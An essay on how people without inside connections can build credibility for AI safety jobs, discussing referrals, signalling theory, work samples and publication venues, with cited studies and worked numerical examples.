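# Building credibility in AI safety without inside connections: work samples, tests and what fieldbuilders can change

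## What does a newcomer have to prove, and to whom?

AI safety is the field that aims to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. People in the field study how AI models behave, test what the models can do, draft laws and company rules, protect models from theft, and recruit and fund others to do this work. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, counts policy and other non-technical work as AI safety alongside technical research.

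The largest AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, employ their own safety and security staff. Nonprofits such as METR, which tests advanced models, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) work outside the companies. Governments run their own institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute. Fellowships give newcomers a first period of supervised work. MATS, a large one, pairs research fellows with mentors for about three months. Funders pay for much of the nonprofit work, and the largest is Coefficient Giving.

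The fullest analysis of the jobs comes from Weronika (2026), a fellow in the fieldbuilding track of the Astra Fellowship, who examined 3,654 AI safety and security postings on 80,000 Hours' job board from March 2023 to March 2026. Research skills appeared in 43 percent of the postings, policy in 24 percent, software engineering in 21 percent, and operations and information security in about 19 percent each. The mix varies considerably by employer.

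| Employer | Postings | Skills most often requested |
|---|---|---|
| Six AI companies | 645 | Information security 49%, software engineering 39%, research 37% |
| 53 nonprofits | 440 | Research 47%, policy 30%, outreach 21% |
| Public bodies | 386 | Policy 55%, research 48%, software engineering 24% |
| Universities | 229 | Research 86%, policy 22%, information security 20% |

Percentages overlap because a posting can call for several skills. Anthropic placed 253 of the company postings and the UK AI Security Institute placed 215 of the public ones, so these two employers strongly affect the table's figures. More than half of the postings came from organisations that Weronika left unsorted, particularly small companies. A public job board also omits jobs that employers fill privately.

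Few of the open jobs suit beginners. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026), a small unsigned survey of eight organisations' hiring pages, found 69 open roles on one day in June. About four were within reach of someone early in their career, while nearly half had an explicitly senior title.

### How large the field is, and where

According to 80,000 Hours, a few dozen people worked full time on risks from advanced AI in 2017, and more than a thousand did by 2025. The later figure comes from a count of about 1,100 full-time posts (roughly 600 technical and 500 non-technical) at about 115 organisations. The count leaves out academics who do such work without calling it AI safety, and its staff numbers are partly guesses from organisations' websites. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* gives a looser estimate of "a few thousand" people working on the most important challenges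 from AI. The AI companies' share of these people is small. In the Bloomberg opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) estimated that their safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight.

The lower estimate is hard to reconcile with another number in the fieldbuilding guide. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, has reached more than 7,000 people, and 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in the field. One course provider can hardly have taught nine-tenths of the field, so either the field has well over 1,100 people or BlueDot counts jobs more generously. "A few thousand" is probably the better figure for late 2026, which is still small compared with the number of people trying to enter. Kairos and Constellation, two fieldbuilding organisations, estimate that fellowships will train around 2,000 research fellows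 and about 300 other fellows in 2026 alone.

No recent count of jobs by city exists. In an old forum thread, *alignment related jobs outside of london sf*, a commenter counted 112 roles on 80,000 Hours' job board: 61 in San Francisco, 16 in London and 35 elsewhere or remote. Those proportions have surely changed since, but Anthropic (2026) states that most of its full-time research roles require relocation to San Francisco. Government jobs in Weronika's data were mostly American or British. Policy work tends to require living in a capital such as Washington or Brussels, and sometimes also requires citizenship.

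AI safety research is more geographically spread out than the jobs. The *ai safety* page from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory tracks English-language articles on AI safety, broadly defined, from 2019 to 2024. Of these articles, 21 percent had an author at an organisation in the United States, 12 percent at one in China and 5 percent at one in Germany. Many people therefore already do relevant work in places where the field's employers seldom hire.

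### The tracks

A track is a kind of work within AI safety, with its own tasks and its own idea of good evidence.

- Empirical researchers run experiments on existing AI models; *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* estimates that more than 80 percent of full-time safety researchers do this.
- Theoretical researchers work on the mathematics of how AI systems learn and behave.
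- Evaluators build tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies in a model.
- Engineers write and maintain the software on which experiments and tests run.
- Security specialists protect models and the computers that hold them from intruders.
- Policy and governance staff analyse and draft laws, standards and company rules, and take them to the people who decide.
- Operations staff handle hiring, money, contracts and events.
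- Fieldbuilders recruit, train, fund or connect people for the rest of the field.
- Communications staff explain AI risk to the public, journalists or officials.

The field calls people in operations, programme management and organisation-building "generalists". 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* lists AI hardware as another path, for people who know the chips AI depends on.

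### Four things a decision-maker wants to know

A newcomer usually has to convince a hiring manager, a fellowship's selection team or a grantmaker, all of whom choose from many applicants. 80,000 Hours reports that some AI safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants, of whom only a small fraction have what the employer is looking for. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy received thousands of applications for a single round of a policy fellowship. At the same time, it was hiring someone to help run the fellowship, and only a few qualified people applied.

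These people first check whether the applicant has the skill to design the experiment, write the memo or run the event. If the applicant really did the work, a finished piece is better evidence of skill than of anything else, because a reader can rerun the code or follow the argument.

Independent judgement is the ability to choose a problem worth solving and to notice without a supervisor that the work has gone wrong. It matters more where managers are scarce, as they are in much of AI safety, and it may be becoming more important relative to skill. Anthropic has introduced a paid research placement for established technical leaders that does not require a background in machine learning. In announcing it, Anthropic argues that as models improve, the ability to frame an agenda and judge what is worth doing is increasingly what matters most in AI research. Finished work shows some of this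 judgement, because a careful reader can see which question the applicant picked, which explanations they ruled out, and where they admit that the evidence is thin. But a single project shows only a few such choices, and a mentor may have made the best ones.

Commitment to the mission matters more in AI safety than in most industries. 80,000 Hours names sincere dedication to AI safety as the one trait that successful fieldbuilders share. Months of unpaid work on a safety problem are some evidence of that dedication, but also of savings, a supportive family or a light job. People in the field still disagree about how much proof of commitment to demand. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a 2026 forum post, objects to asking an established professional to quit a job and take a large pay cut for a three-month fellowship with no post guaranteed at the end. One reader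 replied that such hurdles may usefully select for committed people, but conceded that family obligations would stop some committed applicants. A selector therefore can't tell whether someone who turns down such a fellowship lacks commitment or has obligations to meet.

Reliability is the hardest of the four to judge from written work. An employer wants to know whether someone meets deadlines, raises problems early, keeps confidences and does the dull parts of a job as well as the interesting ones. A finished project shows that its maker finished something once, but an outsider can't tell whether it was on schedule or how many other projects the person abandoned. Someone has to watch the person work for a while. This may be the employer, during a work trial of days or weeks with the team, or a former colleague who can give a calibrated reference, meaning an assessment from someone whose standards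 the reader knows.

How much each quality matters depends on the decision. A hiring manager can supervise a new colleague and correct mistakes in the first month. A grantmaker who pays a stranger to run a project alone has much less chance to do so, and depends more on the applicant's judgement and reliability, which a portfolio shows least well.

### The kinds of evidence

A signal is anything observable that changes a decision-maker's belief about a hidden ability. It is strong when people who lack the ability can rarely produce it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 people apply for a job and 15 of them could do it well. Nine of those 15 have published a software project, but so have 57 of the other 285. An employer who interviewed everyone with a project would see 66 people to find nine good ones, or about one in seven. If the project were so demanding that only six of the unsuitable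 applicants had completed one, the employer would find the same nine by interviewing only 15 people.

A credential is a degree, job title, fellowship or certificate, such as a doctorate in machine learning, that stands in for direct evidence of ability. A referral is a recommendation or introduction from someone the decision-maker already knows, as when a former supervisor writes to a hiring manager who is an old colleague. Employers value referrals because a trusted person's word saves them time and reduces their risk. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) links to a form where anyone can submit the details of a promising candidate. A submission is a referral in this sense only if the staff know the sender.

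An artifact is a finished piece of work that others can open and judge, such as a public code repository with a test for AI models and a report on the results. A work sample is any real or realistic work used as evidence of ability, for instance a briefing from a previous job attached to an application. It is called a work test when the employer gives every candidate the same task, such as writing a two-page summary of a draft law in three hours. People who make artifacts can choose the subject and take as long as they need, so the results show their judgement but are difficult to compare. Work tests make comparison easy, but employers give them only to people they have already agreed to consider.

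### A diagnosis from outside the network

In 2026 an editor with fifteen years' experience in Russian-language media published an account of trying to enter AI safety in mid-career, after moving to the United States. The editor wrote that the entry routes were open but designed for people who were young, academic, English-speaking, and free to relocate or work unpaid for a time. People in mid-career from outside the English-speaking world meet several obstacles. They have rent to pay and dependants to support, so they have to build a portfolio in the hours left over from paid work. Employers discount their foreign degrees or misread the senior posts they held in other countries. They also know nobody who could tell them which organisations are credible or which projects need help.

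They also have to learn a style of reasoning. In many AI safety circles, a good argument lists its assumptions and says how confident the writer is in each claim. The editor considers these habits valuable but specific to the community, and thinks readers may mistake a different style of reasoning for bad reasoning when someone comes from an intellectual tradition where authority comes from synthesis. Unfamiliar phrasing from someone writing in a second language can give the same impression.

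These barriers interlock, and removing one leaves the others in place. A stipend is little use to someone who hears of the fellowship after it has closed, and a free online course does not introduce its students to an employer. Credential mismatch is among the easier barriers for one person to reduce, since a visible project or a clear case study can partly make up for an unfamiliar CV. Individual effort mostly cannot overcome a lack of money or a network. A remote conference ticket, for example, gives access to the talks but not to the introductions that lead to jobs, which happen in person between sessions. The editor therefore addresses most of the proposed remedies to fieldbuilders.

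The editor presents all this as one person's experience, with no survey behind it. The editor also has a stake in the answer, having chosen to build public evaluation sets, software tools and benchmark reports instead of waiting for credentials, and mentions no resulting job. Other sources support parts of the diagnosis. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, written from inside the field, reaches the same conclusion about fellowships and mid-career people.

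Money is a little less of an obstacle than the editor suggests. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists programmes, funded or free to the participant, for people outside the usual pipelines. Most state explicitly that they don't require a doctorate. However, their application windows are short, and many of the winter rounds had closed by October. The best-paid opening is Anthropic's placement, which pays the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year and can be done remotely. It is for professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and staff-level engineers, so the people it frees from money worries already have strong credentials.

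If the barriers reinforce one another, a good work sample solves only the credential problem and leaves its maker as short of money and contacts as before. Relying on work samples can succeed only if they also bring a reply, an interview or a paid task from someone who had never heard of the maker. The strong claim that inspectable work can replace missing credentials and referrals holds only if a stranger opens the work, learns something from it that stays true once the person is in the job, and is willing to act on it even when a colleague is vouching for somebody else.

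## Why do personal referrals count for so much, and whom do they leave out?

AI safety employers rely on referrals largely because they have few people who can train and supervise newcomers. MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, drew this conclusion from 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. The interviewees came from AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks, funders and government bodies.

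The evidence is useful but limited. John Teichman alone conducted and analysed all the interviews and wrote the report. MATS picked the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and few of the interviews covered governance. The report gives impressions, mostly without counts of how many interviewees shared each view, and it relies on employers' own accounts of how they hire. MATS also has a stake in the conclusion, because its fellowship supplies the supervised work and mentors' references that the interviewees said they wanted.

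### From scarce supervisors to trusted references

A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, so an organisation with money for five new posts may have nobody to manage the new hires. It then looks for people who need little supervision, usually experienced researchers who can set their own direction and contribute at once. A bad hire badly hurts such an organisation, because the person uses up supervision that it can't replace. One forum writer, who has talked to dozens of mid-career job-seekers at the field's conferences, adds that funders may take a dismissal as a sign of poor management.

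Employers want to know how someone works over several months with little guidance. A CV doesn't show this, and an interview is too short to reveal it. A publication shows a result, but not how much a supervisor or co-author contributed. MATS Research found that employers gave the most weight to having worked with the candidate, or hearing from a trusted colleague who had. Credentials, interviews and even publications counted for less.

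Referees have to match their praise to the candidate's ability. Employers give ordinary academic letters little weight because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Some also doubted that a three-month fellowship project was long enough to distinguish an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision. If they are right, a finished project on a website is unlikely to show the difference either.

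This explanation doesn't fit every employer. Some large organisations had managers with time to spare but could not get approval for new posts. AI companies fill many of the jobs that involve building safety methods into products with their own engineers, who already know the code and the production standards. A better reference would do little to help an outsider get one of those jobs.

The interviews also suggest that expert judgement will become scarcer. Employers currently want what MATS calls Iterators, who run experiments quickly on an established research agenda. Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors, who create new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over routine experiments. They also described a growing need for Amplifiers, who manage projects and turn technical work into action, and governance employers wanted people with direct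 experience of government. Judging whether someone can choose a good research direction is harder than judging whether their code runs, and fewer people are able to judge it. These are forecasts, and MATS had not formally checked the accuracy of those in its 2024 edition.

### An older complaint about vetting

Funders ran into a similar shortage years earlier. Much of AI safety's early money and staff came from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. In March 2019, *EA is vetting-constrained*, a post by someone using the name EA person, asked why the movement had billions of dollars and a surplus of talented job-seekers but funded so few new organisations. It estimated that at least 10 to 20 young organisations could use the money to hire these people. The post considered two explanations, that grantmakers had very high standards or that they had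 too little time and expertise to find out which projects met them. The author suspected both, with the lack of time explaining much of the problem.

The evidence was a few anecdotes. One grantmaker interviewed a start-up's founders and then rejected them, saying it lacked the expertise to evaluate such projects and so relied more on references. Another start-up approached at least four grantmakers. Three deferred to another, which postponed its decision several times and had still not replied. The author posted anonymously to avoid harming projects that might need money from the people they were criticising.

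Several grantmakers replied, and they disagreed. A manager of the EA Meta Fund, which paid for work that supported the movement itself, said the fund had received fewer applications than expected and had time to vet more. It accepted about a quarter of those it received. A year later it was still getting only about a dozen per round. The manager also said that before this first application round, the fund had found all its grantees through its personal network, which may help explain why so few strangers applied.

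A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) thought the diagnosis was roughly right but too narrow. The grantmaker said funders had already made the obvious grants, and the remaining projects needed more work per grant, sometimes because nobody knew the people involved and sometimes because an inexperienced team needed advice. Another commenter thought the shortage was of senior experts' time, which grantmakers often need for ambitious AI projects because junior experts hesitate to endorse them. One reader objected that venture capitalists back companies without being leading experts in each field. That is true, but they also rely heavily on the strength of the founding team, which is hard to judge when the founders are strangers.

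The post was about grants to projects, so it applies to hiring only by analogy, but the analogy has since become stronger. The Meta Fund could read a dozen applications properly, whereas AI safety employers and fellowships now receive hundreds or thousands. Senior experts with good judgement had the least time to spare in 2019, and MATS Research found the same kind of people in short supply in 2025.

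### What a referral tells an employer

The standard economic model of referrals comes from Montgomery (1991), in *Social Networks and Labor-Market Outcomes*. As Hensvik and Nordström Skans (2012) describe it in *Social Networks, Employee Selection and Labor Market Outcomes*, able workers produce one unit of output and the rest produce nothing. Employers can't tell them apart before hiring, but they learn how good their existing staff are. Able people are also more likely to know other able people. An employer therefore does better by hiring through a referral if its current employee is able, and on the open market if that employee is weak.

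*Information channels in labor markets* (Casella and Hanaki, 2008) gives a version of the model whose consequences are easy to calculate. Half of the newcomers are able. Each newcomer knows one employed person, who matches them in ability with probability α. Several newcomers may share a contact, so only about 63 percent (1 − 1/e) of those whose contact's employer uses referrals receive an offer. If α is 0.8 and employers ask only their able staff for names, an able newcomer has a 0.8 × 0.63 chance of an offer, or about 51 percent, and a less able newcomer has a 0.2 × 0.63 chance, or about 13 percent. Out of 1,000 newcomers of each kind, 494 able people and 874 less able people remain on the open market, so the share of able people there falls from 50 to 36 percent.

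Nearly half of the able newcomers, 494 people, end up in this weaker pool only because of whom they knew and whom their contact happened to name. Employers are right to expect less of the pool on average, and pay in it falls accordingly, but they underrate each of these able newcomers. As more employers recruit through able staff, the open market looks worse, which gives other employers more reason to ask for referrals too.

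Hensvik and Nordström Skans tested parts of the model on 20 years of Swedish employment records. They measured ability using men's test scores from military service assessments, which employers couldn't easily see. About 10 percent of new recruits had previously worked with someone already at the firm. These recruits had higher scores and higher starting pay than other recruits, and their former colleagues tended to have high scores too. The patterns were much weaker when a recruit and an employee had worked at the same place at different times, so working together seems to matter. The records don't show whether the former colleague recommended the recruit.

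A cleaner test requires an employer who hires people regardless of who recommended them. Pallais and Sands (2016), in *Why the Referential Treatment?*, ran such a test on oDesk, an online freelance marketplace. They first hired experienced workers in the Philippines and asked them to recommend others. Then they invited the recommended workers and a random sample of strangers to apply, and hired everyone who asked for $3 an hour or less. The 435 people in the main experiment answered questions about a flight website every other day for 12 days. When their referrers would never see the results, recommended workers submitted their work 76 percent of the time, compared with about 63 percent for the strangers. These recommended workers were also 23 percentage points more likely than the strangers to apply to continue.

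Four months later, Pallais and Sands offered the same workers a job at what looked like a different firm, with no connection to the referrers. The recommended workers were still 11 percentage points more likely to submit their work on a given day. Differences in their CVs did not explain the gap. Even among people with similar CVs and similar results on the first five working days, recommended workers were 17 percentage points more likely to submit on the last day. A friend's recommendation therefore contained information that five days of work had not revealed.

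These were short, routine jobs at very low pay, so the size of the effect may not carry over to research or policy work, but the direction probably does. The referrers in the experiment were mostly friends who got no bonus for choosing well and knew almost nothing about the job. A research mentor who has supervised someone for three months should know considerably more, and has a reputation to protect.

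### Information and favouritism

Referred applicants can also do well in hiring because employees want to help their friends. If referrals work mainly by giving employers information, a newcomer's good work sample might supply some of it instead, but it can't replace a friend's favour.

Records of people already in their jobs can't easily show whether referrals carry useful information or reflect favouritism. In *The value of hiring through employee referrals*, Burks, Cowgill and colleagues studied nine large firms in call centres, trucking and high technology. The firms were more likely to hire referred applicants, even though their skills looked similar to those of other applicants. Once hired, referred workers were about as productive as their colleagues on most measures, although referred truck drivers had fewer accidents. Favouritism could produce this pattern, but Pallais and Sands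 show that informative referrals could too. An employer who trusts referrals will accept a weaker CV from a referred applicant than from a stranger. The two hires then perform about equally well, so the value of the referral doesn't show up in the records.

Referrals can also reflect favouritism. Heath, writing on referrals and moral hazard, notes that employees may refer less qualified relatives, or people who leave once the referral bonus is paid. Pallais and Sands cite a study in which parents' pay growth dropped sharply just when their employer hired one of their children, which suggests that the firm was doing the parent a favour. In their own experiment, the quality of a recommendation depended on who made it, and workers recommended by the worst-performing fifth of referrers did worse than workers with no referral.

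Some of the benefits of referrals don't depend on the quality of the person hired. In Pallais and Sands's experiment on teamwork, pairs had to agree on a slogan using a chat box. About 71 percent of recommended workers submitted the same slogan as their partner when the partner was their own referrer, compared with about 34 percent when the partner was someone else's referrer. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2023) introduced referral programmes in randomly chosen shops of a grocery chain and found that staff turnover fell by 15 percent. Most of the reduction came from employees who had not been referred, probably because staff liked having a say in hiring. Larger bonuses brought in more referrals, but of lower quality.

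No study in AI safety has compared the work of referred and unreferred applicants who were hired regardless of referral, so we don't know how much the weight given to referrals reflects useful information and how much reflects favouritism. The MATS interviews point towards information, since employers wanted references from people who had supervised the candidate and gave little weight to general praise. But these employers were describing their own hiring, and few would admit favouritism to an interviewer.

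### Jobs that never reach the open market

Some employers hire without a public application round. The forum writer who described funders' attitude to dismissals "wouldn't be surprised" if 30 to 50 percent of paid roles in the movement were filled this way, but says the exact figure is hard to know. If this guess is roughly right, a newcomer who only answers advertisements never sees a third to a half of the jobs.

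Such a share would not make AI safety unusual. Pallais and Sands report that people find more than half of all jobs through informal connections. In a Swedish survey that Hensvik and Nordström Skans cite, more than 60 percent of firms had used informal channels for their latest vacancy, while 26 percent had used classified advertisements. The Swedish figures measure something slightly different from the share of jobs found through connections, because a firm can advertise a job and ask around at the same time. But AI safety is unusual in publicly asking people from other professions to join, and those people are the least likely to hear of a job by word of mouth.

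### People outside the network

Distance is the most obvious barrier. A software professional in Bangalore completed a career bootcamp run by the Centre for Effective Altruism in June 2026, after about three months in contact with the field. Through the bootcamp they found opportunities that they would otherwise have struggled to find, but they had trouble keeping up the momentum afterwards because many openings seemed to circulate in private conversations. They also thought the community's diversity efforts had focused on race and gender and paid less attention to geography, class and university prestige. A few others in the group agreed. These are early impressions, and the writer asked readers to correct them.

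People with few contacts who live near Berkeley, London or Washington can attend a talk, meet a researcher and help with a small project, and after a few months someone can vouch for them. A person who needs a visa may not be able to do any of this. Visas can also be an obstacle late in the hiring process, when some employers bring finalists to the office for several days. One established organisation flew in its two leading candidates for a week. A visit like that requires a week off work, and a foreign candidate may also need a visa before the employer has promised anything.

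The demand for calibrated references excludes people in a less visible way. A physicist in Nairobi may have a supervisor who would assess their work frankly and accurately, but a hiring manager in San Francisco can't tell that assessment from routine praise. The candidate loses out because the referee isn't known in San Francisco, and working harder won't change that.

Applicants who write in a second language have a related problem. In the Russian-language editor's account, some readers mistake an unfamiliar style of argument for poor reasoning. A colleague who refers the applicant can prevent this by explaining that the person thinks well but writes awkwardly. But the applicants most likely to be misread often have no one to do this for them.

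Informal conversation also teaches people what employers want. One experienced professional applied to be chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, failed in the first round and couldn't see why. The applicant reported understanding the rejection only after attending an effective altruism conference. In 2021 the person who wrote *EA is vetting-constrained* said that in funding, too, unsuccessful applicants were told only that they had been rejected, while people close to a grantmaker could find out in conversation what the grantmaker was looking for.

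When nobody can vouch for someone, people may judge them by assumptions about a group they belong to. Several people in AI safety told an American with more than twenty years in public health that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for the field. A former colleague could have quickly explained that this person had spent much of their career designing responses to new problems with too little information.

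### What referrals save, and what they cost

Pallais and Sands used the results of their main experiment to simulate an employer who hires half of the applicants. The employer uses CVs, referral status or both to predict each applicant's chance of submitting their work, then hires those with the highest chance.

| What the employer can see | Referred applicants hired | Other applicants hired | Work submitted by those hired |
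|---|---|---|---|
| CVs only | 58% | 39% | 78.5% |
| Referral status only | 85% | 0% | 77.5% |
| Both | 79% | 9% | 79.1% |

Hiring at random would have given a submission rate of 71 percent. An employer who looked only at referrals did almost as well as one who studied every CV, with far less effort. Even without favouritism, a small team with hundreds of applications and one overworked research lead has a strong reason to rely on referrals.

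In the last row, adding referral status to the CVs helped employers only slightly, raising the submission rate by 0.6 points, but it cut the share of applicants without contacts who got a job from 39 percent to 9 percent. In the University of Georgia's *It matters who you know*, the economist Ian Schmutte says that referrals reduce employers' uncertainty, but that social networks tend to follow existing hierarchies of race and class. AI safety employers who recruit from the same circles are also likely to keep missing people who know how a ministry in Jakarta or a power company in São Paulo works, a loss that the simulation leaves out.

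Outsiders naturally respond by producing evidence of ability that doesn't depend on contacts. To see whether this option would weaken the network, Casella and Hanaki added an exam to Montgomery's model that able people usually pass and others usually fail. In most versions of the model, employers kept using referrals even though the exam typically gave better information. The exam has to be expensive to deter less able people from taking it, but that gives employers a reason to avoid it. In an invented example, certified workers earn $80,000, uncertified workers earn $30,000, the exam costs $20,000, and nine in ten able people pass. An able person who takes the exam can expect 0.9 × $80,000 + 0.1 × $30,000 − $20,000, or $55,000. An employer can offer a referred worker slightly more than that before any exam and save almost $25,000 compared with hiring a certified one.

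In AI safety, referrals are more likely to save employers staff time than wages. A newcomer might spend six months of evenings on a project that takes a senior researcher an afternoon to assess, while messaging a former colleague about a candidate takes five minutes. The months of work make the project credible, but researchers may never look at it because assessing it takes too long.

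## What makes a piece of work convincing to a stranger?

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when only able people will bother to produce a signal. In the model, an employer can see how much education applicants have but not how productive they are. Less able workers produce 1 unit of output and able workers produce 2. Education doesn't raise productivity, but less able workers find it harder. An amount y of education takes y in combined money, time and effort for a less able worker, but only y/2 for an able one.

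The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold, t, and 1 to everyone else, so reaching the threshold is worth 1. Reaching it costs t for less able workers and t/2 for able ones. If t is between 1 and 2, only the able workers get the education, and the employer is right to pay them more. In general, a signal separates the two groups when it costs able people less than the reward and costs everyone else more.

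The same reasoning applies to a piece of work. Suppose a careful test of an AI model takes a competent programmer three weekends and someone who lacks the skills fifteen. If both would work up to six weekends to get an interview, only the competent programmer will finish the test.

### Where the signal breaks down

More effort doesn't always make a better signal. In Spence's model, raising the education threshold from 1.1 to 1.9 raises the cost to able workers from 0.55 to 0.95, but the employer learns nothing extra. Similarly, a newcomer who spends six months on a project may prove little more than they would have in six weeks. Spence also shows that a requirement can survive after it stops being informative. If every applicant has a certificate from the same introductory course, employers can't use it to judge ability, but an applicant without one would still look worse.

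The model works only if the signal is easier for able people to produce. But a gifted parent with two jobs may find it harder to spare three weekends than a mediocre graduate does to spare fifteen. When how hard it is to finish a project depends more on circumstances than on ability, finished projects partly identify people with spare time.

Employers can also hold different groups to different standards without discovering the mistake. Spence calls traits people can't change, such as sex or nationality, "indices", and two equally able groups that differ in an index can end up with thresholds of 1.1 and 1.9. The employer's experience will confirm both thresholds, because everyone who clears either one turns out to be able. An AI safety employer might ask for a short write-up from people who attended a familiar fellowship and a published paper from everyone else. Both rules would produce good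 hires, and the employer would never learn that strangers with short write-ups were good too.

Able people gain most from signalling when they are rare. Suppose an able worker who meets an education threshold of 1.1 keeps 1.45 after paying for that education. Without signals, everyone earns the average, which is 1.5 if half of all workers are able but 1.05 if only 5 percent are. Signalling therefore leaves able workers worse off in the first case and better off in the second. AI safety jobs, with hundreds of applicants and few suitable ones, look more like the second case.

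### What one good artifact does to the odds

Real signals are less tidy, because some unsuitable people produce good work and many able people have nothing to show. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how far an artifact should change an employer's mind. Take an invented pool of 1,000 applicants, of whom 50, or 5 percent, could do the job. Strong artifacts come from 60 percent of those 50 and from 6 percent of the other 950. The employer therefore sees 30 strong artifacts from able people and 57 from the rest, and the chance that the maker of any one of them is able is

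0.05 × 0.60 ÷ (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.06) = 0.030 ÷ 0.087, or about 34 percent.

An artifact that raises the probability that an applicant is able from 5 to 34 percent easily justifies an interview, but not a job offer, since about two in three applicants with such an artifact are still unsuitable. A missing artifact is much weaker evidence, and lowers the probability only from 5 to about 2 percent. An employer who rejected everyone without one would lose 20 of the 50 able applicants.

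The result depends on how much more often able applicants produce such work than unsuitable ones do, and here they produce it ten times as often. If 30 percent of the unsuitable applicants could produce it too, as may happen when AI does much of the work, the probability would rise only to about 10 percent. A second piece of evidence as strong as the first would raise the probability from 34 to 84 percent, provided the two could not mislead for the same reason. Two projects that relied on help from the same friend could mislead for the same reason.

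### Properties that matter

A newcomer can improve a work sample by making it harder for unsuitable people to match, or by making it more likely that someone will look at it. A hypothetical project might test whether a chatbot agrees with users' false claims more often in Swahili than in English.

| Property | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the role | An essay on why AI safety matters, sent to a team that tests models | The Swahili test, sent to the same team |
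| Clear authorship | Four names and "we" throughout | A note that the applicant designed the test and wrote the code, a friend translated the claims, and an AI tool drafted the charts |
| Reproducibility | Screenshots of striking answers | The code, claims, model version and raw answers, with instructions for regenerating the main result |
| Stated limits | "More research is needed" | "We tested one model on 200 claims, and clumsy translation could explain part of the gap" |
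| Difficulty of faking | A summary of other people's papers | A new result whose author can predict what would happen if the reader changed the test |
| Low cost of checking | Sixty pages, with the finding on page 41 | One page with the finding, a chart and links to the answers behind it |

Relevance matters because, as Spence points out, a signal can be easy to produce for people with one kind of ability but give an employer no evidence of another kind. An elegant proof is weak evidence that its author can run a conference. Unclear authorship also weakens the evidence, because people who couldn't have done the hard part alone can also show papers where it's unclear who did what.

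A mistaken or invented result can look the same as a correct one in a paper, but releasing the code and data lets readers tell them apart. Few readers will rerun everything, but careless authors who make it possible risk having their mistakes found. Stating specific limitations is also useful because, unlike a general caveat, it requires understanding the experiment well enough to know where it is likely to fail.

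The first few minutes of reading matter most, because how quickly a stranger can check an artifact often decides whether it counts as evidence at all, even though quick checking doesn't make the evidence stronger. Reading the 87 strong artifacts in the example would take nearly 44 hours at half an hour each, but only about seven hours at five minutes each. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing people for a new team, described finding it much easier to take on someone familiar than to vet "a random person from the internet".

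The best work samples are hard to make and easy to check. A security flaw may take weeks to find and a minute to confirm, and a computer can check a formal proof that took months to write. Forecasts and policy judgements are much harder to check quickly, so people who produce them have more to gain from having someone else vouch for their work.

### What third parties can add

When the maintainers of a public software project accept a contribution, they become responsible for maintaining the code, and they usually discuss it in public first. A hiring manager can read that discussion in a few minutes and see how the contributor responded to criticism. Larger changes are stronger evidence, since maintainers also accept spelling corrections.

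An independent replication, in which someone with no stake in the result repeats the work and gets the same answer, is stronger evidence that the finding is true than that the author has good judgement, because trivial findings can replicate too. Replications also take time and bring the replicator little credit, so a newcomer can't count on one and can at best make the work easy to replicate.

A dated public history, such as a year of code changes or research notes, shows false starts, repairs and steady effort, so it provides some evidence of reliability as well as skill. Authors can falsify some dates on their own files, but a year of dated replies from other people is harder to fake.

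Peer review, in which experts assess a paper before a conference or journal accepts it, is the most familiar form of assurance, but it is unreliable. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, compared pairs of reviewers who had read the same paper without knowing who wrote it. The reviewers' ratings had a correlation of 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement. Tomkins and colleagues calculated that averaging the ratings of four such reviewers would raise the reliability to 0.63. They also cite an experiment at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which suggested that a second committee would accept only 38 to 64 percent of the papers the first had chosen. Neither newcomers nor employers should therefore read much into one rejection.

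### Forums, preprints and journals

Many AI safety researchers publish first on LessWrong, a public forum where knowledgeable readers may respond within days. The AI Alignment Forum is a more selective offshoot. Transformer reports that new members must first earn "significant trust" from existing ones, and that the suggested way to do this is to post a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. A job in the field is not enough. Favouring work over credentials helps outsiders, but they need time to write a lot, and existing members have to notice their work. The audience is also narrow. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has warned that some claims popular on LessWrong lead established academics to dismiss its users as overconfident. A good forum post might impress an AI safety nonprofit but do nothing to persuade a university department.

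A preprint is a paper released before peer review, usually on arXiv, the main repository for physics, mathematics and computer science. Until 21 January 2026, someone with an email address from a recognised university or research institute could generally submit a first paper without further checks. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that first-time submitters now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, attributed the change to a rise in fraudulent submissions.

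According to *Math Endorsement*, the instructions for mathematicians, an account can receive automatic endorsement if its owner has an institutional email address and has claimed a paper that a co-author submitted earlier. Everyone else has to find an endorser, ideally someone they know personally who works on the subject. People without such a contact can look up who wrote related papers, check which of those researchers may endorse, and write to one. They may attach the paper, but they must not email large numbers of people or keep asking the same person.

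An endorsement only confirms that the paper and its author belong in the field, so it is a much weaker recommendation than a job reference. Requiring one still gives people with contacts an advantage at a stage where a university email address used to be enough. Some endorsers make the process fairer to strangers. Monperrus, a researcher who receives many requests, has published three conditions: a LinkedIn profile with a verified identity, a complete draft, and a satisfactory result from an automated AI review. A stranger can meet all three without contacts, although the last depends on how well the AI judges unfamiliar work.

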